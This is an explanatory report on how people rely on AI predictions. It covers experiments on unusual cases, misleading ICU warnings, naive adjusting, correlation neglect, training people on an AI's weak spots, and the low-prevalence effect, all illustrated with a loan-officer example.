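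However, the difference in overall agreement also appeared among participants who never saw the AI's predictions on the test cases. They can't have been relying on it less, so their own judgments about young defendants must have happened to differ more from the model's. The COMPAS results also make caution an unlikely explanation, because agreement there was lower on unusual cases in all three groups that worked without the predictions, but in only one of the three groups that saw them.

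On routine ICPSR cases, participants tended to agree with the AI slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right, although the difference was significant in only one condition. Their disagreements were therefore no better than random. On unusual cases, they agreed significantly more often with correct predictions than with wrong ones in three conditions, but in two of those three they couldn't see the predictions. The results are consistent with people having some useful independent judgment about young defendants and losing part of it when they see the AI's answer.

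In BIOS, participants agreed with the AI slightly more often on the unusual cases and accepted more of its correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that short biographies left people less confident and readier to accept the AI's answer, while longer ones made them confident enough to overrule it when it was right. That may be part of the explanation, but participants without any help also agreed more often with the correct predictions on short biographies and were more accurate on them, perhaps because short biographies contain fewer distracting details.

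### Interactive explanations

In a study by Liu and colleagues, participants who could experiment with a prediction through interactive explanations were no more accurate than those with static ones, and they agreed with wrong predictions about as often. The researchers had expected them to find more of the AI's mistakes. On the ICPSR task, the group with interactive help throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often of all six groups, though not significantly more often than the group with static help throughout. Participants still found interactive help more useful on both tasks about defendants. They also took longer with it, about 12 minutes compared with 7.

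Liu and colleagues asked participants which three facts had influenced them most, and the answers offer a clue to what went wrong. In ICPSR, participants who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often than other participants. They were less likely to name the facts most closely related to the outcome (earlier failures to appear, arrests and convictions). In COMPAS, participants who had used interactive explanations named race and sex more often. Being able to change a defendant's race on the screen may draw attention to race, whether or not it deserves that attention.

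An explanation can also make people doubt a correct prediction. In pilot sessions with 15 students, one participant asked why a violent charge made the AI more likely to predict that a defendant would keep to the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who face serious consequences may be more careful. The display showed only which way the charge shifted the prediction, so a participant who couldn't think of a reason might well conclude that the AI had made a mistake.

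### Experiments with different results

In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin found the reverse of the ICPSR pattern. According to Lai and colleagues' summary, people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. This can be reasonable, because the right amount of reliance depends on the gap between the model's accuracy and the person's own. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 65% on unfamiliar cases while a person's falls from 75% to 55%, she has more reason to follow the model on those cases than on familiar ones. People may sense their own difficulty more easily than the model's.

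Lai and colleagues' own experiment also gives reason to doubt that people help most where a model is weakest. They asked 240 crowd workers to write keyword rules for when to trust a model that detects toxic comments. On comments from the population the model was trained on, where it was already strong, the model restricted by these rules did better than either the model or keyword rules alone. When the model was trained on a different population, the rules improved it, but keyword rules alone did better still.

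People overrode an AI well in an image-classification experiment. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, had 132 crowd workers sort 256 photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, dog and oven. Up to eight levels of visual noise made the objects harder to recognise. Participants could see how strongly an AI favoured each category for 192 of the photographs, and worked alone on the other 64. They rated their confidence in every answer and learned the correct one immediately after. The AI was less accurate than people for one group, about as accurate for another, and more accurate for the third.

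All three groups were more accurate with the AI than without it. The researchers compared the participants' accuracy with that of an imaginary participant who is right whenever either the person or the AI would have been right alone. Real participants came close to that standard, so they must have accepted most of the AI's useful suggestions and rejected most of its bad ones. The group with the weak AI was clearly more accurate than the AI itself, which rules out simple copying. The other two groups were closer in accuracy to their AI, so their results are weaker evidence against overreliance.

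The researchers had trained the AI on all eight levels of noise, so the noisiest photographs were hard but not out-of-distribution. Participants could also tell at a glance that a picture was poor, and the AI's uncertainty appeared as pale shading across several categories. A loan officer reading the file of the builder whose customer paid late sees no similar sign that the case is difficult.

In another experiment, nurses made serious mistakes when they followed an AI. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested an early-warning tool for intensive care. The researchers also describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern for each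 patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with an annotated display of the patient's vital signs, or with both.

Participants' scores depended on how much higher they rated emergency patients than other patients. Their scores were 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. If unaided nurses rated emergency patients 7 on average and the others 4, a 100% drop in score would close that gap, and a 120% drop would mean that they worried more about the patients who weren't in danger. Adding annotations to the predictions didn't significantly change their effect, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

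Nurses working without the AI easily handled some of the cases it got wrong. A hospital applying the break-even rule might measure the nurses' advantage over the AI when they work without it, find that it is large, and send them the flagged cases. But much of that advantage may disappear if the nurses see the AI's misleading predictions. The hospital needs to measure the advantage under the nurses' actual working conditions, or withhold each prediction until the nurse has made an assessment.

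The nurse experiment grouped cases by how accurate the AI's prediction was, not by whether the patient was routine or unusual. An AI can be wrong about a routine patient or right about an unusual one. The results therefore show how people respond to bad advice, whatever its cause, but not whether they can tell from the patient that bad advice is likely.

### What could explain the differences

Knowledge of the task is the most obvious explanation. Almost everyone can recognise a chair, but few crowd workers know much about who fails to appear in court. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think their participants did well partly because they knew how good they were at the task. Liu and colleagues report that participants overrode wrong predictions more often in BIOS, where they had strong intuitions, than on the tasks about defendants. Yet the nurses also had relevant knowledge and could judge many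 cases without help. According to AI Frontiers, follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses couldn't reliably recognise when the AI was right, and the researchers don't attribute this to a lack of effort.

Whether people can check the AI's answer may also matter. If the AI suggests "oven", a participant can look at the picture again and check for an oven door. A 20% risk of an emergency can't be checked that way, because it is compatible with both a stable patient and one about to collapse. A suggestion that people can verify is safer to show them than one they can only weigh against their own opinion.

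The experiments also differed greatly in how much feedback participants received. Participants in the image experiment saw the correct answer after each of 192 assisted decisions, so they had many chances to learn when the AI failed. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment saw the outcomes only for the few training examples. In most real work, including lending, feedback is slow or incomplete.

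When people get no feedback on a model's performance, they need some other basis for trusting it. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021) describes three randomized experiments on the rules of thumb they use, and finds that an important factor is how often the model agrees with them. This could easily mislead a loan officer. If she and the AI agree on 45 routine applications, such as those from bakeries, she learns that they assess such cases similarly, but very little about how the AI will assess a builder with a late-paying customer.

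Even with prompt feedback, people may misjudge when to rely on an AI if almost all of that feedback comes from routine cases. If 1% of cases were unusual, 192 assisted decisions would include about two unusual ones. The participant would form an accurate impression of the AI's overall reliability but learn almost nothing about its reliability in unusual cases, where she most needs that information.

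Telling people about a change in the data doesn't clearly solve the problem. According to Liu and colleagues, the people Chiang and Yin studied knew about the distribution shift and relied on the model more. Liu and colleagues' own participants had no signal that young defendants were unusual, and those in ICPSR agreed with the model less. These results don't show that awareness increases reliance, because the two experiments differ in other ways. An experiment could settle the question by giving the same cases to four groups: one with feedback, one with notice of the shift, one with both and one with neither.

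### How to design experiments with mixed cases

Experimenters should report results for routine and unusual cases separately, because a single average depends on the mix of cases they chose. In ICPSR, unaided people were 7.5 points less accurate than the AI on routine cases and 0.9 points more accurate on unusual ones. The AI's average lead is therefore 3.3 points if half the cases are unusual, but 7.1 points if only 5% are. A lender who saw only the 3.3-point figure would greatly overestimate how well people compare with the AI in ordinary work.

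The nurse experiment shows roughly how much harm an average can hide. On its least favourable figures, nurses did 53% better with accurate predictions and 120% worse with misleading ones. If 5% of predictions were misleading and the rest accurate, nurses would still do about 44% better on average. A hospital looking only at that average would adopt the tool, and might not notice that its nurses had become worse than useless at ranking the 5% of patients with misleading predictions.

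Recalculating an average for a different mix of cases assumes that the mix doesn't affect how people treat each kind, but it may. People may become suspicious of the AI if every other case is unusual, and may stop looking for unusual cases if they see only one a week. Liu and colleagues' equal split gives precise results for both kinds of case, but it can't show how people behave when unusual cases are rare, as they are in most deployments.

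A realistic mix requires more participants or more cases per person, which is probably one reason for using an equal split. In each condition of Liu and colleagues' experiment, 216 people judged ten unusual cases each, producing 2,160 judgments. If only 5% of the cases were unusual, a participant judging 20 cases would see one. To get as many judgments of unusual cases, the experimenters would need ten times as many participants, or the same 216 people judging 200 cases each. To limit the extra judgments needed, they could give most participants an equal split and a smaller group a realistic mix. If the two groups treat unusual cases similarly, the experimenters can trust the larger group's results for both mixes. If they don't, the experimenters have learned that the prevalence of unusual cases affects how people treat them.

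The unusual cases should also differ from the routine ones in a way that matters in real work. Liu and colleagues changed one attribute in each task and used a sharp cutoff, so a defendant aged 24 was unusual and one aged 25 was routine. They acknowledge that real differences are often gradual. A more important limitation is that their participants saw only the facts that the model used, so the experiment couldn't include anything like a broken leg or the builder's telephone call. It tested whether people can judge a model outside its training range, so its disappointing results don't show that people would fail to use a decisive fact that the model lacked.

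An experimenter could test that by adding a relevant note to a few files, such as proof that a builder's largest customer has settled his debt, and an equally vivid note with no bearing on repayment to others. People who override the AI after both kinds of note are responding to a story whether or not it is relevant. Without the irrelevant notes, the experimenter would mistake their overrides for good judgment.

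To measure reliance, the experiment also needs a group that judges the same cases without seeing the AI's predictions. Liu and colleagues had such groups, and without them the ICPSR results would have looked like good evidence that people trust a model less outside its range. The difference between how often each group agrees with the AI shows how much the predictions changed people's answers. Experimenters should calculate this difference separately for correct and wrong predictions, because more agreement is helpful when the AI is right but harmful when it is wrong.

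Twenty decisions in ten minutes are also a poor guide to what people do after months of working with an AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. They separate the effect of assistance at a given time into parts:

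- The *immediate effect* compares people who are using the AI for the first time with people who have never used it.
- The *habituation effect* compares people who have used it all along with people using it for the first time.
- The *global effect* compares people who have used it all along with people who have never used it, and is the sum of the other two.

Suppose that a new AI raises loan officers' accuracy by four points at first, but after a year they check its recommendations less carefully and their accuracy falls by six points. The global effect is a two-point loss, but a one-day experiment would show only the four-point gain. Officers' behavior could also change differently in routine and unusual cases. They might improve their decisions on routine bakery loans by learning not to second-guess the AI, but also stop asking builders, the unusual cases, about their customers, which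 wouldn't help. Calculating the effect separately for each kind of case would reveal this difference.

Wang and Baiocchi also define a *skilling effect*, which compares the unaided decisions of people who have just lost the AI with those of people who never had it. This effect matters in experiments that switch the AI on and off for the same person. In the image experiment, participants did 48 photographs with the AI and then 16 without it, four times. They had already practised with the AI before each unaided set, so their unaided accuracy might have been different if they had never seen it. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have the AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop using it at different times.

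Their method assumes an AI that gives a single recommendation and doesn't change during the trial. They note that many language models don't fit this description, although the same concerns about changing behaviour apply to them. With a language model, an experimenter also has to decide what counts as following its advice, since a doctor may accept one diagnosis from its answer and ignore the rest. Splitting cases by whether they resemble the training data is often impractical, because the experimenter may not know what that data contained. The nurse experiment avoids this problem by sorting cases by how good the AI's answer was, which requires only the answer and the correct outcome.

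## Why people correct both kinds of case alike, and what helps them tell the two apart

Suppose the small-business lender's AI also forecasts each applicant's sales for the coming month, and the loan officer can change a forecast before she uses it. The AI's forecasts are $2,000 too low on routine cases and $20,000 too low on unusual ones. If she adds $11,000 to every forecast, her figures will be $9,000 too high on routine cases and $9,000 too low on unusual ones.

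In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues found a milder form of this habit, which they named *naive adjusting*. People who do this change an AI's predictions by amounts that are too similar on *inliers*, which resemble the training data, and *outliers*, which don't. The officer would still be adjusting naively if she added $8,000 on routine cases and $14,000 on unusual ones, and she would miss by $6,000 on each.

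No single correction can fix this. If she adds the same amount c, between $2,000 and $20,000, to every forecast, she is off by c − $2,000 on a routine case and by $20,000 − c on an unusual one. The two errors add up to $18,000, so changing c reduces one only by increasing the other by the same amount.

How much harm the habit does depends on how many cases are unusual. If 5% of cases were unusual and the officer left the forecasts alone, the average error would be $2,900. If she added $11,000 to every forecast, it would be $9,000. She would do better to leave the forecasts alone unless more than about 39% of cases were unusual. An officer who learned how much to correct from a training course full of unusual applications could therefore make the forecasts much less accurate in an ordinary week.

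In an online experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, participants who faced both inliers and outliers deviated from the optimal prediction by 143% to 176% more than participants who faced only one kind. For example, if people who saw one kind missed the optimum by 4 units, people who saw both would miss it by about 10 or 11.

The people who saw only outliers came much closer to the right answer, so the difficulty of outliers can't be the whole problem. Participants apparently had trouble switching between small and large corrections.

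### Warnings and endorsements

If people have trouble switching, a message that marks the kind of case might help. In a second experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested a *warning*, which appeared when a case's values were outliers, and an *endorsement*, which appeared when they were inliers. Warnings reduced participants' deviation from the optimal prediction by 35% on average, endorsements by 28%, and both together by 49%.

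Using both warnings and endorsements helped more than warnings alone, which is a little surprising. If every outlier carries a warning, a case without one must be an inlier, so an endorsement adds no information. Participants may not have known that every outlier carried a warning. Or they may have known but not thought about what a missing warning implied, in which case the endorsement reminded them to leave a good prediction alone. A lender that wants its officers to stop tampering with routine forecasts may need to endorse those forecasts as well as warn about unusual ones.

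The two messages together probably don't remove the whole effect of mixing. In the first experiment, participants who saw both kinds of case deviated 2.43 to 2.76 times as much as those who saw only one. Cutting that deviation by 49% would still leave them deviating 24% to 41% more. This estimate is rough because it applies a reduction from one experiment to a baseline from another.

The percentages also measure distance from the best possible prediction, not from what eventually happens. A shop's sales vary for reasons nobody can foresee. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of $20,000, and the messages bring the officer from $10,000 to $5,100 away from the best possible prediction. Her typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting actual sales then falls by only 8%, from about $22,400 to $20,600. A manager looking at the accounts might not notice the change, even though her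 judgment has improved as much as in the experiment.

Some cases lie close to the boundary between the two messages. At a lender whose youngest past borrower was 25, a 24-year-old founder is what DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call a *fringelier*, because his age is only just outside the range of the training data. He gets the same warning as an 18-year-old, although the AI is probably almost as good at assessing him as it is at assessing someone of 25. One might expect people to overcorrect such cases. In a third experiment that included fringeliers, the benefit of warnings and endorsements held up. That is encouraging, because any cutoff for a warning is somewhat arbitrary. (A later section explains how software computes one.)

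Both messages depend on the values in the file, which makes endorsements risky when the file is missing something. The builder whose customer paid him eight months late and the café beside the closing factory both have ordinary-looking files, so both would get an endorsement. It would encourage the officer to trust the AI when she has good reason not to. A lender could reduce this risk by wording the endorsement narrowly, as in "All values are within the range of past applications," which software can check. "The AI is reliable on this application" goes further than the check does, and for the builder it is false.

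### Averaging one's own prediction with the AI's

The builder's case calls for a different kind of help, because the AI's problem there is a missing fact. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) studied such cases in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They proposed that people fall into *naive advice weighting*, which means that they settle on

final prediction = w · (own prediction) + (1 − w) · (AI's prediction),

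and use the same weight w whether or not they have valuable private information.

Suppose a bakery owner has to forecast tomorrow's sales. From past sales, the AI predicts 100 loaves. The owner reads the same figures a little too pessimistically and predicts 90. On an ordinary day she has no extra information, so 100 is the best forecast available. If w is one half, she averages the two forecasts and predicts 95, so she has relied on the AI too little. On another day, a school has phoned to order 40 extra loaves, so the best forecast is 140. The AI still predicts 100, and she predicts 130. Averaging the two gives 115, so she has relied on the AI far too much.

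The algebra shows why one weight fails in both directions. Let g be the AI's forecast, e the owner's error in reading the shared data, and u the effect of what only she knows. Her own forecast is g + e + u and the best one is g + u. The weighted average misses the best forecast by

w·e − (1 − w)·u.

Any weight w on her own forecast brings in some of her error when u is zero, and when u is large she uses only the fraction w of u. Even if she varied w from day to day, no weighted average would be right on the day of the school's order, because the two forecasts, 100 and 130, are both below 140. She should instead start from the AI's 100 and add the 40 loaves it couldn't have included.

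Averaging isn't a foolish habit, though. Suppose that her misreadings have a standard deviation of 10 loaves, and that an order for 40 arrives on one day in ten, unrelated to her misreadings. The constant weight with the lowest average squared error is

w = E[u²] / (E[u²] + E[e²]) = 160 / (160 + 100) ≈ 0.62.

With that weight, her typical distance from the best forecast is about 7.8 loaves, compared with 10 if she ignores the AI and 12.6 if she always follows it. She achieves complementary performance while treating every day alike, so she may see no reason to change. But the rarer her private information is, the less of it she uses under the best constant weight. If an order arrives on only one day in a hundred, that weight falls to 0.14, and her forecast includes only about 5.5 of the order's 40 loaves.

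Balakrishnan and colleagues asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. The participants tended towards naive advice weighting, which increased their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

A second experiment tested *feature transparency*, which means showing people which inputs the algorithm uses. This reduced error by 25%, even though the algorithm could remain a black box. The officer needs to know that the AI counts late payments and that the form has no place for the reason behind them, but she doesn't need to know how the AI weighs them. A third experiment tried to get people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of private information, as the bakery owner does when adding 40 to the predicted 100. This reduced error by 34%.

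One way to get people to do this is to ask them only for the adjustment. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* includes a proof that, when people make random errors with the shared data, this gives more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast. The section on override controls has more on this result.

Naive weighting and naive adjusting are different mistakes, and a lender could look for each in its records. Suppose the officer can forecast sales perfectly on her own. Her forecasts are then $2,000 above the AI's on routine cases and $20,000 above on unusual ones. If she averages the two forecasts with equal weights, she adds $1,000 to the AI's forecast on routine cases and $10,000 on unusual ones, which is too little on both. If she adjusts naively, she adds too much on routine cases. An officer who averages needs to hear that some of her disagreements deserve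 full weight. Telling a naive adjuster the same thing would not stop her from overcorrecting routine cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

One possible reason people go on averaging their opinion with the AI's when they have nothing to add is that their opinion feels like separate evidence, even if they formed it from the same file as the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around this mistake, which it calls *correlation neglect*. People make it when they treat the AI's recommendation as independent of their own information although the two share evidence.

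Suppose the officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before reading his payment record. The record shows late payments of a kind four times as common among borrowers who default, which raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. The AI has used the same record and also predicts 50%, so she learns nothing new from its prediction. If she treats the prediction as independent confirmation, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%.

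That answer would be right if the AI had based its prediction on equally strong evidence that she hadn't seen, such as a tax record. Two matching opinions can justify either 50% or 80%, depending on the evidence behind each one.

Correlation neglect can also spoil a good override. In the builder's case, the officer reads the poor record, then learns by phone why it is poor, and correctly concludes that his risk is back at 20%. Then she sees the AI's 50% and treats it as new evidence against him, which moves her odds from 1 to 4 back to 4 to 4, or 50%. The late payment still counts against him, even though she understood the call, because she counted it again when she used the AI's estimate.

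Amin and colleagues separate the benefit of AI assistance into two parts. Let v(H) be the value of the person's own information, defined as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve by using it well, and v(A, H) the value of having the AI's signal as well. The *marginal value* of the AI is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

The actual benefit is this marginal value minus a *behavioral penalty* for using the AI's signal badly. Someone who reasons perfectly has no penalty, so extra information never makes her decisions worse on average. For everyone else, assistance does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

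An AI's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to its marginal value. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of the AI's marginal value, v(A | H), to its standalone value can be any non-negative number, and give a very rare disease as an example. In a version with invented numbers, one patient in 1,000 has the disease, and a doctor should treat only if the probability is above 20%. The doctor's observations multiply the odds by 30, which raises the probability to about 3%. The AI has different evidence of the same strength, so it also reaches about 3%. Neither would justify treatment, but together they raise the probability to 47%, so an AI that is useless alone can be very valuable to a doctor who has other evidence.

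The penalty depends on *overlap*, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. Amin and colleagues find three patterns as the AI improves:

- With low overlap, the person benefits even from a weak AI, until the AI becomes so good that it does better alone.
- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, a better one helps her, and a very good one does better without her.
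- With high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the officer estimates a number from 20 independent measurements, each with an error variance of 100. The AI has measurements of the same quality, 80% of which she already has. She combines her average with the AI's as if they had no measurements in common, so the shared ones count twice. The table gives the average squared error.

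| Measurements the AI has | Officer alone | AI alone | Officer with AI, double counting | Officer with AI, no double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, of which 4 are shared | 5.00 | 20.00 | 5.28 | 4.76 |
| 20, of which 16 are shared | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.17 |
| 25, of which 20 are shared | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.00 |

The weak AI has one measurement that the officer lacks. She would gain from it if she could pick it out, but she loses more by giving double weight to four others. In this model, if she has m measurements, the AI has n, and the overlap is ρ, then seeing the AI makes her less accurate whenever

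n < m(2ρ − 1).

This can't happen when the overlap is 50% or less. The losses in the table are also small, because the shared measurements are good evidence even when counted twice. Double counting would do more damage where a single misleading fact, such as the builder's record, dominates both opinions.

Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a stable property of a field of work. They argue that it barely changes as the AI improves, if the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of accessible sources. In the officer's queue, however, overlap differs from one application to the next. The bakery's file contains nearly everything she knows about the bakery, but the builder's file lacks the decisive fact. If she gives her own opinion the same weight in every case, she doesn't account for this difference.

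The same distinction limits their conclusion that the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. That conclusion is about averages across a field. It need not hold for a case like the builder's, because more data of the kind already in his file won't show that his customer has paid.

### What the evidence from radiologists and fact-checkers adds

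Radiologists seem to make this mistake in practice. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who compared radiologists' use of AI predictions with ideal Bayesian reasoning. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they didn't account for the correlation between the two. The researchers concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

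These two errors can partly cancel. In the example of the late payments, an officer who gives the AI half the weight she should give to independent evidence would multiply her odds by two instead of four, and end up at 67% instead of 80%. The right answer is 50%, so distrusting the AI has brought her closer to it. Persuading her to trust the AI more would make this decision worse, but would help in cases where the AI has separate evidence. Training that increases trust without explaining what the AI's prediction is based on could therefore make decisions better or worse.

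A later study of fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), points to another cause. It found that people respond too little to AI predictions mainly because they overestimate the precision of their own information, and less because they underestimate the AI. If that is right, people would need feedback on their own accuracy more than they need to hear how accurate the AI is. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), an interview with Moehring about the work with radiologists and fact-checkers, describes the results in both fields as disappointing.

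The fact-checking study doesn't rule out correlation neglect. According to Amin and colleagues, its method assumes that a person's chance of being right depends only on how likely the AI's signal makes each answer. They point out that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence, which is also when double counting occurs. Overconfidence and correlation neglect could easily coexist, and they would be hard to tell apart in an officer who sticks to her first opinion. An experimenter could separate them by varying how much of the AI's evidence a participant has already seen, while keeping the accuracy of both the same. People who neglect correlation would respond to the AI in the same way each time, which overconfidence alone wouldn't explain.

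### Teaching people where the AI is weak

Instead of marking each case as it arrives, the lender could prepare its officers in advance, most simply with a general warning that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments in a medical context testing whether telling people about an AI's biases and errors would protect them from adopting those biases. As the title indicates, it helped. This is a good reason to warn people when an AI has a known bias. But a general warning doesn't help an officer tell routine cases from unusual ones, and if she becomes equally suspicious of all of them, she will lose accuracy on the bakeries.

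More specific training tries to show people which cases to be suspicious of. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag) proposes that people first solve a set of selected examples and then, with help, generalise from them to the rest of the task, so that they form an accurate mental model of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The selection matters because a random set of practice cases, like ordinary work, would include very few unusual ones. A trainer who includes many should also say how rare they are, or the officer may start her job expecting them to be common.

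The difficult part is generalising from the AI's failures. Suppose the officer sees the AI fail on a beekeeper. She might conclude that it fails on beekeepers, on farms, or on any business that earns most of its money in summer, but only one of these may be true. Seeing the AI get a dairy farm right would rule out the conclusion that it fails on all farms, and seeing it get an ice-cream seller right would count against the one about summer businesses. A good set of examples therefore needs to include the AI's successes too, especially on cases that resemble its failures.

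The trainer can also state the rule outright. Software can search past decisions for groups of cases in which people should have relied on the AI more or less than they did, and describe each group in plain words. For an AI that looks at road scenes, the rule might be to ignore it on highways at night and use it in cities by day. People then don't have to guess which other cases an example applies to, but the description has to match the group the software found. If the AI is weak on beekeepers but the rule covers all "seasonal businesses", officers will also start overruling it on ice-cream sellers.

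*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends that such descriptions be actionable, so that people learn both whether to rely on the AI and how to override it if it is wrong. They should also be short, easy to remember and limited to the groups with the most impact. The paper recommends keeping them short because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, that people who saw more details about an AI had too much information to handle and became worse at detecting its errors.

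"Impact" here can mean the number of decisions a rule would improve. Suppose seasonal businesses make up 40 of every 1,000 applications, and officers are 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI on them. If officers remember the rule and use their own judgment, the lender gains four correct decisions. A rule about beekeepers, who make up two applications in 1,000, gains only 0.8 even if officers are 40 points more accurate than the AI. The lender should teach the rule about seasonal businesses first, unless mistakes about beekeepers are much more expensive.

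Both kinds of training need past cases with known outcomes, and there are few of these for unusual cases. Any estimate of the AI's accuracy on 20 past beekeepers is therefore imprecise, and a lender that searches through many small groups is likely to find some misleading results. If the AI is 90% accurate in every group and the lender examines 100 groups of 20 cases each, its measured accuracy will be 75% or less in about four of them by chance. Officers who learn rules based on those four groups will override the AI where it is usually right. Before teaching a rule, the lender should check it on cases that were not used to find it.

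A warning that a value is outside the training range doesn't require any outcome data, so it is especially useful for new kinds of case. But it meets only half of the requirement to be actionable. The officer learns that the 22-year-old founder is unlike past borrowers, but not whether the AI's forecast is too high or too low, or by how much. Once enough such borrowers have repaid or defaulted, training can teach officers the direction and size of the correction, but by then the lender can also retrain the AI on those borrowers.

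The methods therefore help with different kinds of unusual case. The table applies them to the five applications from the first section.

| Application | Warning based on the file | List of the AI's inputs | Training on weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder aged 22 | Yes | No, age is on the list | Only after some young founders' outcomes are known |
| Beekeeper | Yes, if the form records the trade | Only if the form doesn't | Weakly, with 20 precedents |
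| Builder with a settled debt | No, and an endorsement could mislead | Yes | Partly: it can teach officers to ask about late payments |
| Café beside a closing factory | No | Yes, if the officer knows about the closure | No, the past outcomes are out of date |
| Shop with a faulty credit score | Rarely | Partly: it shows which inputs to check | No |

The list of inputs is easy to provide and covers the two cases that a warning misses entirely. It works only if the officer has the missing fact, recognises that it matters, and judges its effect correctly. A warning requires less of her, but she has to keep noticing it after months of routine work, which the next section discusses.

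Training can also go out of date, because the AI may change after the course ends. Amin and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which an update that made an AI more accurate could still make the people working with it perform worse, because they relied on it too much. People can also rely on an updated AI too little. An officer who has learned that the AI is poor at judging seasonal businesses will keep overruling it after an update fixes the problem, until somebody tells her.

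## Attention when unusual cases are rare

A loan officer who knows where the AI is weak may still miss an error that follows 99 sound recommendations. She may miss it because she now wants stronger evidence before she objects, because she has stopped reading the files closely, or because months of agreeing with the AI have made her worse at assessing loans herself. These causes need different remedies. A bonus for catching errors may make her more willing to object, but it won't restore a skill she has lost.

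### The threshold for objecting

Wanting stronger evidence can be rational. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separately measures how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily she says yes. Suppose the officer forms an impression x of how wrong the AI's recommendation looks for each application. When the AI is right, x varies around −d′/2 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is wrong, x varies around +d′/2 with the same standard deviation. The distance d′ between the two averages is her *sensitivity*. She objects whenever x is above a threshold c, her *criterion*.

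Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong. After she sees x, the odds that this one is wrong are p/(1 − p) · e^(d′x). If a missed error costs M and a mistaken objection costs F, she should object when those odds exceed F/M, which puts the threshold at

c = (1/d′) · ln[(1 − p)/p · F/M].

She then catches a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of the AI's errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

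With d′ = 2 and both kinds of error weighted equally, c is 0 when half the recommendations are wrong, and she catches 84% of the errors. When 1% are wrong, c rises to 2.3 and she catches about 10%. In 1,000 applications with 10 errors, she finds one and misses nine. With c at 0, she would have found more than eight, but she would also have rejected 157 correct recommendations. If a lender rewards accuracy, an officer who misses nine errors in ten may therefore be doing what it asks.

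Equal costs are seldom realistic, though. The next table keeps the errors at 1% and makes a miss more expensive.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a mistaken objection | AI errors caught, of 10 | Correct recommendations rejected, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 16 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 89 |
| 99 | 8.4 | 157 |

To get back to catching 84%, she has to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a mistaken objection. Incentives seem to help people do this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets quickly and accurately, although rarity still had the stronger effect. Better evidence is a more efficient way to catch more errors. If the officer could also see bank statements, and this raised d′ from 2 to 3, she would catch 49% of the errors while treating misses and mistaken objections as equally bad, with about one mistaken objection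 in 1,000 applications.

The high threshold is right only while errors stay rare. Suppose the factory closes and the AI is now wrong about 20% of the applications from that street. With the best threshold for this new error rate, an officer would catch 62% of the AI's errors. An officer who still expects a 1% error rate would still catch 10%, and she has little reason to change her threshold until she learns of the failures.

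### Experiments with rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which participants looked for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also became much quicker to answer that there was no tool.

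Expertise doesn't prevent people from overlooking rare cases. The trade-press report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

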